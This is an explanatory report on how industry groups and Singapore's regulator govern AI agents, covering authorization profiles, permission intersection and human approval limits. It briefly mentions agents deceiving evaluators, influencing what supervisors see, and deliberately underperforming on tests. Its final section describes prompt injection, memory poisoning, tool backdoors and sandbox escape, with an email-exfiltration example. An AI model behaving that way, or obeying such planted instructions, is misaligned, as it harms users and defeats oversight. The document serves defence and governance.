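# Technical governance of multimodal models and AI agents: what industry groups have agreed and where they still differ

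## The groups that write shared rules, and what their agreement commits anyone to

Technical governance of artificial intelligence means rules applied to AI systems through technical means, such as tests before release, limits on what a system can access, monitoring, and signed records of what it did. For example, if a company requires a manager's approval for every payment, technical governance is the software that blocks a payment until a manager approves it. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable models, along with many firms that only use them, have tried to agree on some of these rules through industry groups and joint pledges. Much of that effort concerns multimodal models and AI agents.

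A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio and video. For example, someone can photograph a tax form and ask the model which box to fill in. "AI agent" has no settled definition. The working description in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) is a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. An email assistant asked to arrange a dentist's appointment, for instance, finds the clinic's message, checks the calendar, picks a free hour and writes back to confirm. It needs access to the mailbox and calendar, and permission to send messages in its owner's name. If it misreads the clinic's message, it books the wrong day, whereas a chatbot making the same mistake gives its user a wrong answer, which the user may notice. Some agents are also multimodal, since they navigate websites using pictures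 of the screen.

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a more exact test to decide who may join. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, judged on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities. A model released this December therefore has to beat the models that were already in wide use last December, but it can trail several newer rivals and still qualify. Because the twelve-month cutoff keeps moving forward, a company that stops improving its models will eventually no longer meet the definition.

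### The World Economic Forum's working group

The World Economic Forum started an AI Governance Alliance in June 2023. A year later, Cathy Li reported in *Shaping the future of artificial intelligence* that it had more than 350 members from over 280 organisations. It is now called the *AI Global Alliance* and has over 1,200 individual members from more than 600 organisations. They work in seven tracks, which range from energy use to an awards programme for companies, and only one is chiefly about technical rules for advanced systems.

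That track began as the Safe Systems and Technologies working group, and its most recent report still uses that name, but the alliance's website now presents it as the World Economic Forum's *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities*. Its stated purpose is to bring together chief science officers, technical leaders and AI developers to build consensus on the safe deployment of advanced AI, including multimodal models, agents and "world models" (models that predict how an environment will change). It also wants to foster shared technical standards and address the technical governance problems that come with putting agents into daily life and industry.

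In practice, the alliance put agents first. When it met in San Francisco in May 2024, Li reported, it was already sorting them by function, by physical or virtual form, and by autonomy, meaning how far an agent chooses its own way to reach a goal. Members also discussed the governance practices they thought agents would need, including audits after the fact. Three reports followed, all written with the consultancy Capgemini and summarised in the World Economic Forum's *Our Reports*. The first, in 2024, was a primer on agents, and the second, in 2025, offered a way to classify and evaluate them. The third, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), is a playbook for companies that deploy agents. It introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written record of what one agent may do in one workflow. The group's remit includes multimodal models, but in these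 reports they matter mostly as the models that agents run on. Shared rules for images, audio and video have had to come from other sources.

The playbook of May 2026 ends with a list of about seventy outside contributors and their jobs, including one from each of five large American developers. Three of these five hold policy posts. OpenAI's contributor works in public policy planning, Microsoft's is a director of public policy for responsible AI, and Meta's is an AI policy manager. The other two are Amazon Web Services' director of responsible AI and a senior director of engineering at Google. None of the five has the title of chief scientist, which is a little odd for a group that describes itself as a gathering of chief science officers. A few other contributors do have such titles, including people at Hitachi and Huawei.

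The playbook's contributor list includes nobody from Anthropic, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The absence of the last three matters for any rule about models whose trained parameters the developer releases for anyone to run. Other Chinese companies did contribute, including Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance and Lenovo. Most of the remaining contributors come from firms that buy, resell or advise on AI (a Brazilian bank, several consultancies, makers of business software), from universities, and from non-profits such as the Future of Life Institute. The list is weak evidence of where any company stands, because a missing company may have been busy or uninvited, and a listed one may have lent one employee for an interview. Still, the mix of contributors helps explain why the playbook is about how an ordinary organisation should authorise an agent it has bought or assembled, and much less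 about how a laboratory should train one.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. These six companies were still its only members in June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), described the organisation to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*. The Forum is a non-profit of the type that US tax law reserves for business associations, though it has a policy against lobbying. Its scope is narrower than that of the World Economic Forum's group, and its main concern is large-scale harm to public safety, above all from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks.

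The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–2025 names four workstreams: biological risk, the use of AI in cyberattack and defence, the security of the models themselves, and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Forum's *Updates* now also lists a fifth workstream, on nuclear risk.

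Member fees fund the organisation and brought in $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which are small sums for the companies concerned. A separate AI Safety Fund of $12 million, which the founding firms set up with philanthropic donors, pays for outside research. It gave $4 million to twelve recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to eleven in November 2025, for work on subjects including the evaluation of agents and synthetic content. Each member has a seat on the board, and here too policy staff hold most of the seats, including Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer.

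The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a firm that joins to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The firm must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the models' risks, have a safety review process that can delay or suspend a release, and promise at least three years of financial support. The published terms include no penalty for a member that later lets its review process lapse.

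Between October 2023 and July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published eighteen short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. They draw mostly on discussions with experts. Forum staff interviewed safety experts at the member firms and held workshops with them for *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. *Foundational Security Practices* combined discussions with the firms' security experts and material the firms had already published. A biology working group that included outside specialists met regularly, and its discussions informed three briefs. According to the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, experts review the cyber papers before release, partly because a careless paper on AI-enabled attacks could help an attacker.

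The strength of this method is that the people who describe a safeguard often run it. That is also its weakness, because the firms are the main source of information about their own conduct. They also pay for the papers, and their representatives oversee the body that publishes them. Nobody compares a firm's account of a practice with what the firm does in any of the steps just described. The papers are good evidence of what six developers are willing to describe publicly as sensible.

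### Other groups, and who belongs to what

Three other groups work on parts of the same problem. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, published a paper in 2025 on detecting failures in agents as they happen, and the World Economic Forum drew on it for the playbook. MLCommons is an engineering consortium that builds shared benchmarks. Its executive director and two staff members who lead its work on the safety of agent products contributed to the playbook in 2026. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) lists the Safe AI Agent Consortium, a cross-industry collaboration, among the ongoing projects that support its model of agent safety.

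Two more recent ventures involve the developers directly. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the meeting. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The three were considering a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan who say the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

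The table sets these memberships side by side. A dash means that the relevant list or news report does not name the company.

| Developer | Contributor to the World Economic Forum playbook, May 2026 | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord meeting, 2026 | Planned standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Director, responsible AI (Amazon Web Services) | Member since 2024 | – | – |
| Anthropic | – | Founder, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
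| Google | Senior director, engineering | Founder, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | AI policy manager | Member since 2024 | Yes | – |
| Microsoft | Director, public policy for responsible AI | Founder, 2023 | – | – |
| OpenAI | Public policy planning | Founder, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | – | – | Yes | – |
| Nvidia | – | – | Yes | – |
| ByteDance | Global head, responsible AI policy | – | – | – |
| Huawei | Chief AI security scientist | – | – | – |
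| Tencent | Senior expert | – | – | – |

Only Google and OpenAI appear in every column. The Chinese developers appear only in the column with the least demanding commitments.

### Four kinds of agreement

A claim that AI companies have "agreed" on a rule may rest on a discussion report, a best-practice brief, an open technical standard or a signed pledge. These commit people to very different things, and treating one as another causes a good deal of confusion.

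The World Economic Forum's playbook is a discussion report that combines the results of working-group meetings, workshops and long interviews. According to its disclaimer, these results "do not necessarily represent the views of the World Economic Forum", nor those of all its members and partners. An OpenAI employee is among the contributors, but this does not oblige OpenAI to fill in an ACAP. The report binds an organisation only if that organisation adopts it. A bank, for example, could require a completed profile before any agent goes live, and its own risk department would enforce that rule. The World Economic Forum offers the model as an early contribution towards standardisation and expects to revise it.

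A best-practice brief draws more directly on what particular firms do, but it does not prescribe anything. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on tests by outsiders, says it describes "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", and adds that the Forum's members often differ in what they want from such tests and how they approach them. It covers practices that various members have "used or considered", so a reader cannot tell whether six companies follow a given procedure or one company once thought about it.

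Some of these papers support a stronger reading. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports an "emerging industry consensus" on which hacking abilities should trigger extra safeguards, and lists individual companies' thresholds side by side. Every member has published its safety framework, so anyone can check the claim against them. But the paper adds no obligation, and each company is bound by its own framework, if by anything.

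Open technical standards commit companies in a different way from pledges. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, specifies how an agent connects to outside data and tools. No company has to sign it, but a firm that wants other people's agents to use its service through the protocol has to format its messages as the protocol specifies, or the connection fails. This binds firms more tightly than any pledge but covers less, since a product can exchange messages correctly and still protect its owner's files poorly. Implementations of the protocol can let a user grant an agent one tool for one task, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that the security of such controls depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees alone".

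Some shared rules are formal standards, which a recognised committee drafts and approves. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. The World Economic Forum's group tried to align its playbook with this standard. Following a formal standard is normally voluntary too, unless a contract or law requires it.

A signed pledge is the only one of the four in which a named company promises something. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to identify and manage intolerable risks from their most advanced models and to publish how they would do so. The Frontier Model Forum describes these commitments as voluntary. It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, and by the Forum's count twelve major developers had done so by April 2025. That count covers developers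 in general, so it does not show what share of the sixteen kept their word. It is harder to hold companies to what their frameworks contain, because each company sets its own thresholds. The White House accord is also voluntary, as is an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities that the Forum's members signed in March 2025, although Meserole told Congress that all six members are party to it.

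Rules can pass from one of these forms to another and become more formal as they do. Safety frameworks are the clearest case. A few companies wrote them voluntarily, and the Seoul signatories then promised to have them. The Frontier Model Forum later published briefs on what a framework should contain and reports on how to implement one. INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, now has a project to write a formal standard for them. Meserole cited the project in the same testimony. As of May 2026 its designation was INCITS 594-202x, where the "x" stands for the undecided last digit of the year.

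## Deciding what an agent may do

A company can learn what an AI agent is capable of from its documentation and a few trials. Deciding what to let it do is harder because the answer changes from one job to the next. For example, a company might reasonably let an email agent send meeting reminders to colleagues but not write to customers about refunds. According to the foreword of the World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook, organisations in its working group understood their agents' abilities but struggled to define what each agent should have permission to do. The ACAP is meant to answer that question, and it builds on the classification scheme that the Forum published in November 2025.

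### Describing the agent

The World Economic Forum's 2025 paper describes an agent along seven dimensions. Function and use case are what the agent does and where, such as cleaning floors in a home. Role is the breadth of its tasks, so a tool that only prepares tax returns is a specialist, while an assistant that handles a diary, emails and web searches is a generalist. Predictability depends on whether the same input always produces the same output. The paper rates autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose how to reach its goal, separately from authority, its permissions, which range from read-only access to full administrative control. Environment ranges from simple settings, where the agent has complete information and little changes, to complex ones with missing information, shifting conditions and other agents whose behaviour affects the result.

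The paper distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its authority, using a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. The vacuum finds its own way around the furniture, so the paper rates its autonomy as medium. Its authority is low because it can only sense, move and vacuum, and a bad choice would probably just leave a corner dirty. A personal assistant works across email, calendars, messaging and office software, and it can act in its owner's name. A bad choice there might send a private document to the wrong client. Larsen's companion article for the World Economic Forum, *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, compares the two and concludes that the assistant requires much more scrutiny.

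The scheme is useful in practice because whoever deploys an agent can adjust both its autonomy and its authority. If a firm lets its assistant send messages that it previously only drafted, the assistant's authority has grown even though the model is the same, and the World Economic Forum recommends that oversight grow with it. The firm should give the assistant access only to what the task needs, log its actions, and require a person's approval for sensitive steps. The firm's software should also cut the assistant's permissions when it detects something unusual. A firm can also restrict where an agent operates, for instance by confining a robot to one zone.

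Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, borrowed the distinction from the World Economic Forum's paper, which it credits. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) uses "action-space" for roughly what the World Economic Forum calls authority. It uses two versions of a software engineering agent to show that action-space and freedom to decide can vary separately. To diagnose a fault, one version can search and read any file it chooses, but it cannot change anything. The other can do more damage because it can browse the web and modify files, but it has less freedom to decide because it needs a person's approval at each step or must follow a fixed procedure.

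The ratings are imprecise. The 2025 paper rates the vacuum's environment as moderately complex, while Larsen calls it relatively simple. The paper also classes the vacuum as deterministic, while noting that it may take routes nobody specified. This imprecision matters little for a vacuum cleaner, but it matters more for an agent that handles payments. The paper provides no scale for measuring authority, so a purchasing department that rates such an agent's authority as "medium" has not clearly defined what the agent may do. The classification is most useful as a list of questions to settle before writing down limits.

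### What the ACAP records

The World Economic Forum recommends that a firm settle some of those questions before the ACAP by adopting general guidelines for all its agents. These should define terms, state who can approve what, and help staff decide whether a job needs an agent at all. An agent is suitable if someone can define success without specifying every step. If the steps are fixed in advance, ordinary automation is more predictable. Early projects should be limited to work where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. Employees may also build small agents for themselves, but these need an ACAP once they connect to company systems, work across teams or take actions with serious consequences.

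A firm that uses the same agent for purchasing and for customer service writes two ACAPs. Each ACAP has seven sections, labelled A to G. The right-hand column below shows them filled in for an invented agent that buys office supplies.

| Section | What the firm records | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's mission, its limits, when it must hand over to a person, and a named owner | Orders supplies and hires equipment; never signs leases; the head of purchasing owns it |
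| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, types of data and jurisdictions | Takes requests from staff in France; reads supplier catalogues; writes to the ordering system |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Which actions the firm permits, permits on conditions, or prohibits | Up to €500 alone; above €500 and up to €5,000 with approval; nothing above €5,000 |
| D. Controls and enforcement | How software enforces each limit | The ordering system rejects any order over €500 that lacks an approval code |
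| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results needed for release and for any wider authority | 300 trial orders with none over the limit |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent did, what went wrong, and what the firm changed | A log of every order, and a note of the day engineers replaced the model |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Who approved the agent and when they must look again | The head of purchasing and a risk officer sign; they review it every six months |

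Section C contains the register of consequential events, which are actions or outputs with a significant legal, financial, security, safety or reputational effect. For each one, the firm records the action, why it is consequential, whether anyone can reverse it, what check must come first, who approves it, and where the request goes if there is a problem. An entry for the invented agent might cover orders above €500. It would say that the order commits the firm to pay, that the firm can cancel within a day, that a purchasing manager must approve it, and that unanswered requests go to the head of purchasing after four hours. Software can do the check instead of a person by applying a fixed rule, such as refusing any supplier who is not on an approved list.

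Section D covers how the limits in Section C are enforced. Every limit needs a specific place in the software that enforces it, and the World Economic Forum recommends deterministic controls, meaning limits in ordinary software outside the model that give the same result every time. Telling the model not to spend more than €500 would not satisfy this, since the model might misread the instruction or an attacker might manipulate the model into ignoring it. A firm also cannot rely solely on a second AI system to enforce a critical limit.

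The payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, is an example of strong enforcement. According to IMDA, before each monthly run the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which records the agent can use and the most it can transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The same hardware holds salaries and bank details, so the agent never sees them. Even someone who completely fooled the agent could not make it transfer more than the limit, though a mistake within the limit could get through.

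The ACAP overlaps with three kinds of technical document. A model card describes a model's characteristics, training data, test results and known limitations. A system card describes how a developer has built the model into an application, and covers the risks and safeguards. An agent card lists an agent's components, tools, memory and interfaces. The developer can write all three without knowing who will use the product. According to the World Economic Forum, none of them tracks how much authority an agent has in a specific use. For example, two firms could buy the invented purchasing agent with identical cards, and one could set a spending limit of €500 and the other €50,000. The ACAP is meant to fill this gap, with the agent card supplying technical detail for Section A.

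### From design to retirement

The firm fills in the profile over three phases. At the end of each phase, it has to meet set conditions, which the playbook calls a gate.

In the design phase, the people who build the agent and the people who will use it write the draft together. The builders document its abilities, tools and known weaknesses. The users define the job, the limits and the consequential events. Both groups settle the architecture before they assign a risk tier, because the same agent can be harmless or dangerous depending on its tools, its memory and the checks around it. They must also consider parts that several agents share, since a flaw in one model could affect every agent the company runs on it. The deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results, and a separate risk owner must both approve the draft before it passes the gate. By then the planned software must be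 able to enforce every limit, and the company must have decided what test results it will require.

Engineers then build the controls and test the agent in a sandbox, a closed copy of its working environment where it cannot do anything irreversible. The World Economic Forum recommends trials with missing information, broken tools and hostile inputs, and warns that an agent may behave deceptively during a test. Staff also rehearse emergency steps, including pausing the agent, withdrawing its access and undoing its work. The agent may go live only when the controls work in the production system, test results meet the firm's thresholds, monitoring is active and approvals are recorded. It starts with conservative settings.

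The monitoring phase lasts as long as the agent is in use, so its gate is a recurring check. Staff must be able to reconstruct each consequential event, including the sources and tools involved, the person who approved it and the outcome. They repeat the original tests at intervals to see whether performance has declined. They should immediately contain and investigate an agent that shows certain warning signs, such as gathering unusual amounts of data or passwords, trying to influence what its supervisors see, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

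Suppose the head of purchasing now wants to raise the invented agent's solo limit from €500 to €1,000. The agent has to meet the standard of evidence for wider authority already set out in Section E, in new tests as well as in daily use, so a few good months are not enough. The evidence must cover safety and also usefulness, such as accuracy or time saved compared with a human buyer, weighed against the agent's running costs. It must also come from the exact version in use, because replacing the underlying model makes the agent a different system. The firm updates the register and the controls, and the owners sign again.

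An agent must also be re-authorized on a fixed schedule, after incidents, when its behaviour gradually changes, and whenever its scope, tools, context or risk tier changes. For example, expanding into a second country would require reassessing the risk tier even if the spending limits stayed the same. People must review updates before they take effect.

Retirement is the last entry in the record. The firm removes the agent's passwords and tool access, shuts down any automated processes that still call it, and hands its work to a person or a replacement. The World Economic Forum warns that without care, the old agent might keep acting after everyone believes it has stopped, or its duties might end up with nobody supervising them.

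### When one agent calls another

An agent often passes part of its task to another agent. If the second agent has more permissions than the first, the first could get around its own limits by asking for help. The World Economic Forum closes this gap with a short rule. The called agent may do only what its own ACAP and the caller's ACAP both allow:

effective permissions = called agent's permissions ∩ caller's permissions

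The symbol ∩ means intersection, the set of things that appear in both lists. For spending limits, the intersection is the smaller number. In a longer chain, the rule applies at every link, so permissions can shrink but never grow.

Take the invented purchasing agent, which may spend €500 alone and €5,000 with approval. An equally invented event-planning agent, limited to €2,000 per order, asks it to hire some chairs. The ceiling is now the smaller of €5,000 and €2,000:

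min(5,000, 2,000) = 2,000

An order for €400 goes through without approval. An order for €1,200 needs a person's approval because the purchasing agent's own profile requires it above €500, even if the event planner could have spent €1,200 by itself. An order for €3,000 fails, although the purchasing agent could have placed it, with approval, if an employee had asked for it directly.

IMDA extends the idea to people with a rule of thumb that employees should not be able to give an agent more permission than they have themselves. If the employee who started the event planner could spend only €1,000, the ceiling in the example would drop to €1,000.

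Under the intersection rule, a coordinating agent cannot pass on authority it lacks, so it needs every permission that its specialist agents will use on its behalf. A coordinator with ten specialists could end up with very broad powers, which conflicts with the principle of giving each agent only the access it needs. IMDA warns against this kind of single "all-powerful" agent in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. A firm can partly avoid the problem by writing one ACAP for the whole group, with separate limits for each component. The playbook treats agents that work together in a single deployment this way, so the intersection rule matters most when agents with separate profiles call each other.

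It also limits each action but not the total. If the €2,000 cap applies per order, the event planner can place two orders of €1,500 each and spend €3,000. To prevent this, both agents' software has to check a shared running total. The World Economic Forum acknowledges more generally that agents can each pass every test and still break company policy when they act together.

### Whether people can approve everything

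Many of the limits above end with a person clicking "approve". How much protection that gives depends on how many requests arrive. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a large company's agents send 1,200 approval requests a day, and that a careful check takes two minutes:

1,200 × 2 minutes = 2,400 minutes = 40 hours

The company would need five people working eight-hour days with no breaks or other duties. One person doing the whole job would have 24 seconds per request. The approval log would look the same either way, with 1,200 entries and a name beside each.

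The World Economic Forum's playbook acknowledges that reviewers grow tired and less vigilant, that agents may act faster than people can check, and that supervisors may not understand what they see. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement, adds to these problems, and reviews can become "performative rather than substantive". The playbook calls the attention fatigue "evidenced" but cites no study for it and gives no figures on how quickly reviewers tire or how many bad requests they let through. The mechanism is plausible, but a firm needs to know the size of the effect when deciding how many approval requests to assign to one person.

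As remedies, the playbook proposes rotating approvers, managing their attention, setting time limits for passing a request up the chain, and running regular exercises with cases whose right answer is already known. Rotation may keep people fresher, but the company still needs 40 hours of checking a day. If the exercises add planted cases equal to 5% of the daily total, reviewers have 60 more requests to check, which takes another two hours.

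Planted errors are probably worth the time, though. IMDA suggests watching how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since very few rejections or very fast answers may mean that they are approving requests without checking them. The rejection rate is hard to interpret by itself. If the agent makes a bad request 1% of the time, perfect reviewers will reject 12 of the 1,200 requests and inattentive ones will reject none. Both rates are low, and a very good agent would also produce a low rate. Planted errors remove much of the ambiguity. If reviewers catch only 30 out of 60, the company knows they are missing about half of the errors of that kind.

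Only a shorter queue reduces the 40 hours, so the playbook also recommends saving human review for consequential events and flagging cases where the agent is uncertain. Dayos, an automation company with headquarters in Singapore, took a similar approach with an agent that handles its internal IT requests. According to the case study in IMDA's framework, the company scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

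If the invented company's 1,200 requests split the same way, people would have to approve 360 of them, which would take 12 hours, and handle another 120 entirely themselves. A small team could manage this, but the saving depends on putting each type of request in the right group. Dayos reports that it retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no error rate for the automated 60%, so it is better evidence that sorting is practical than that it is safe.

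Another approach is to let one approval cover many actions. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a type of command can be permanent within a project. When a command is complicated, the agent explains in plain language what it will do. With lasting permissions, a dangerous command can resemble one that the user approved earlier, so CodeBuddy checks for suspicious commands and can require fresh approval even if they match an approved pattern. This check may miss some dangerous commands.

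The 2025 World Economic Forum paper distinguishes two roles for people. With a human "in the loop", the agent prepares an action and a person makes the final decision. With a human "on the loop", the agent acts within set limits while a person watches, receives alerts and can step in. The paper recommends the first arrangement for risky or unpredictable settings and the second for stable ones. The second avoids a queue of actions awaiting approval, but the person may step in too late, for example after a payment has left the account. Individual approval makes most sense for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and within the reviewer's expertise. For other actions, a firm has to rely mainly on fixed limits such as spending caps.

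IMDA recommends that the system refuse an action by default if supervisors can't be reached to approve it, or if no approval policy covers it. Refusing can cause problems, such as a late order, but it keeps agents from acting without approval when supervisors are overloaded.

### What the ACAP leaves open

The playbook requires a firm to set a risk tier for an agent, meet the test standards for that tier and review the agent on schedule, but it gives no numerical thresholds, such as an acceptable error rate, a spending limit or an interval between reviews. One company could release the hypothetical purchasing agent after it handled 90% of trial orders correctly, while another could require 99.9%, and both could have a complete ACAP.

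There is a reasonable case for leaving the numbers out, since an error rate that is acceptable for ordering paper would be unacceptable for ordering medicines, and the World Economic Forum wants firms to use their existing risk categories. But without numbers, the playbook gives auditors no benchmark for judging whether a company's profile was strict enough, so they can use the record only to check whether the company followed it. The people who must sign the ACAP are also mostly, perhaps entirely, the firm's own staff, including the owner who wants the agent to go live.

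Another gap is how to resolve conflicting authority between agents that work for different companies. Suppose a buyer's agent may commit its firm to up to €2,000, while the seller's agent treats any acceptance up to €5,000 as final. If they agree on €3,000, it is unclear whether there is a deal. The playbook raises this kind of conflict but states that it does not define a universal way to resolve it. The intersection rule could set the ceiling at €2,000, but only if each firm could reliably read the other's limits. One proposal for this is "agent passports", portable credentials that other companies could verify.

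Some firms avoid the problem by restricting which systems agents can use. According to IMDA, MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, by default confines agents built into outside suppliers' software to those suppliers' own systems, so an agent in one product normally cannot access another. This limits the risk but also makes agents less useful, since a lot of office work involves moving between products.

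There is little evidence that the ACAP improves anything. The World Economic Forum intends the framework to speed up deployment, lower risk and make accountability clearer, but its playbook includes no case study of a firm that has completed a profile, no count of firms using one, and no comparison of failures before and after. The Singapore examples offer some indirect support, because companies there use several of the same parts, including risk tiers, hard spending limits and named owners. However, these examples describe the companies' own systems and cover the parts separately.

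### Singapore's framework

The Singapore framework addresses many of the same issues from a government's perspective. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Companies do not have to follow it, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

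IMDA organises its advice under four headings: limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It covers the last of these more fully than the ACAP does. IMDA is concerned that employees who hand their work to agents may lose the basic skills they need to check it, or to take over when an agent fails. The ACAP has stricter paperwork requirements, with one record per deployment and named approvals at each gate. A firm could use the ACAP as its form and consult IMDA's guidance when filling it in, particularly on how to tell when human review has stopped working.

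IMDA has also revised its framework quickly, releasing version 1.5 in May 2026 with feedback from more than 60 companies and most of the case studies described here. In October the government was running trials of agents and reviewing its rules to account for more autonomous systems, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). A week later, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways, it released a starter kit for testing them. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. Such tests could supply some of the evidence that Section E of the ACAP requires but leaves each firm to design.

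## Protecting agents from hostile instructions

An ACAP limits what an agent may do, but an agent can stay within those limits and still follow an attacker's instructions. For example, an email agent may have permission to read its owner's inbox and send messages. A stranger could send the owner an email with hidden instructions to collect the sensitive messages in the inbox and forward them to the stranger. An agent that followed these instructions would only be reading and sending mail, which its owner allowed. The Frontier Model Forum uses this example to explain prompt injection in its June 2026 brief on agent security. Three months earlier, in a filing to the US government, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) had called prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness in large language models".

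### How prompt injection works

A language model receives the developer's rules, the owner's request and a stranger's email as a single stream of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and material to read. A sentence in the email can therefore work as a command.

In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text, perhaps to make a shop's chatbot ignore the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants the text where an agent will later read it, such as in a web page, a document or the output of a tool. The email attack is indirect, since the owner did nothing unusual and might never see the instructions. Prompt injection is older than agents, but an agent that follows the injected instructions may alter company records or send a file that nobody can retrieve.

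Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, and an attacker can corrupt these too. Suppose the stranger's email gets the agent to save a note that the owner's accountant has a new address. A month later the owner asks the agent to send the accountant some tax records, and it sends them to the stranger. By then the owner may have deleted the original email. The Frontier Model Forum calls this memory poisoning. It can be hard to detect, because an attacker can change an agent's behaviour a little at a time.

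Attackers can also reach an agent through its tools. When an agent calls an outside service, such as a PDF converter, the result goes straight into the text that the model reasons over. Whoever controls the converter can therefore insert instructions, as well as run harmful code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites a Tencent analysis that lists both backdoors in the servers that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol and fake servers that steal access keys.

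### Layers of defence

The Frontier Model Forum's brief groups defences by whether they are applied in the model, in the controls around it, in the harness (the software that manages the model's prompts, memory, tool calls and sequence of steps) or in the tools.

Developers can train the model itself to resist hostile instructions. Some teach it an instruction hierarchy, an order of precedence for conflicting instructions. The developer's or deployer's standing instructions outrank anything from an untrusted user or a third party, so the model should read a stranger's email without obeying instructions in it. Some developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour during training, to make it give weight to security when it reasons.

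Such training can help a good deal. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) measured its effect on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the easiest tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. In these tests, an agent must chain several tool calls to finish a user's task despite planted text meant to make it do something else.

| Version of the model | Finished the user's task | Carried out the attacker's task |
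|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.85% | 4.24% |
| Trained on good examples | 31.82% | 0.91% |
| Also trained to prefer the better of two answers | 28.18% | 0.00% |

The first round of training made the model both safer and more useful. The second removed the remaining successful attacks but cost about four percentage points of completed tasks. The zero is less reassuring than it looks. The percentages fit a test of 330 trials, and a model that really gives in 0.9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 330 independent trials without a failure:

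(1 − 0.009)^330 ≈ 0.05

The model was also weak and finished less than a third of its users' tasks. It may have failed at some of the attackers' tasks for the same reason. A more capable model would be better at both kinds of task.

Deterministic controls limit the damage when the model does follow a hostile instruction. For example, the owner's software could let the email agent write only to approved addresses. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent should have only the access its current task needs. A sandbox restricts which files the agent can open and which networks it can reach. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, in which an agent browses without the user's credentials, so it can compare hotel prices but cannot get into the user's hotel account.

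A sandbox needs to restrict access to both files and networks. Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic's explanation that an agent under an attacker's control can use whichever is unrestricted to escape the limits on the other. An agent with no network connection can't send stolen files anywhere, but if it can edit system files, it may be able to give itself a connection. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts with network access off and can change files only in the project it is working on. By contrast, people often run the open-source assistant OpenClaw directly on their own computers with their own permissions. Huawei Cloud warns that an attacker who takes over such an agent gains full control of the machine.

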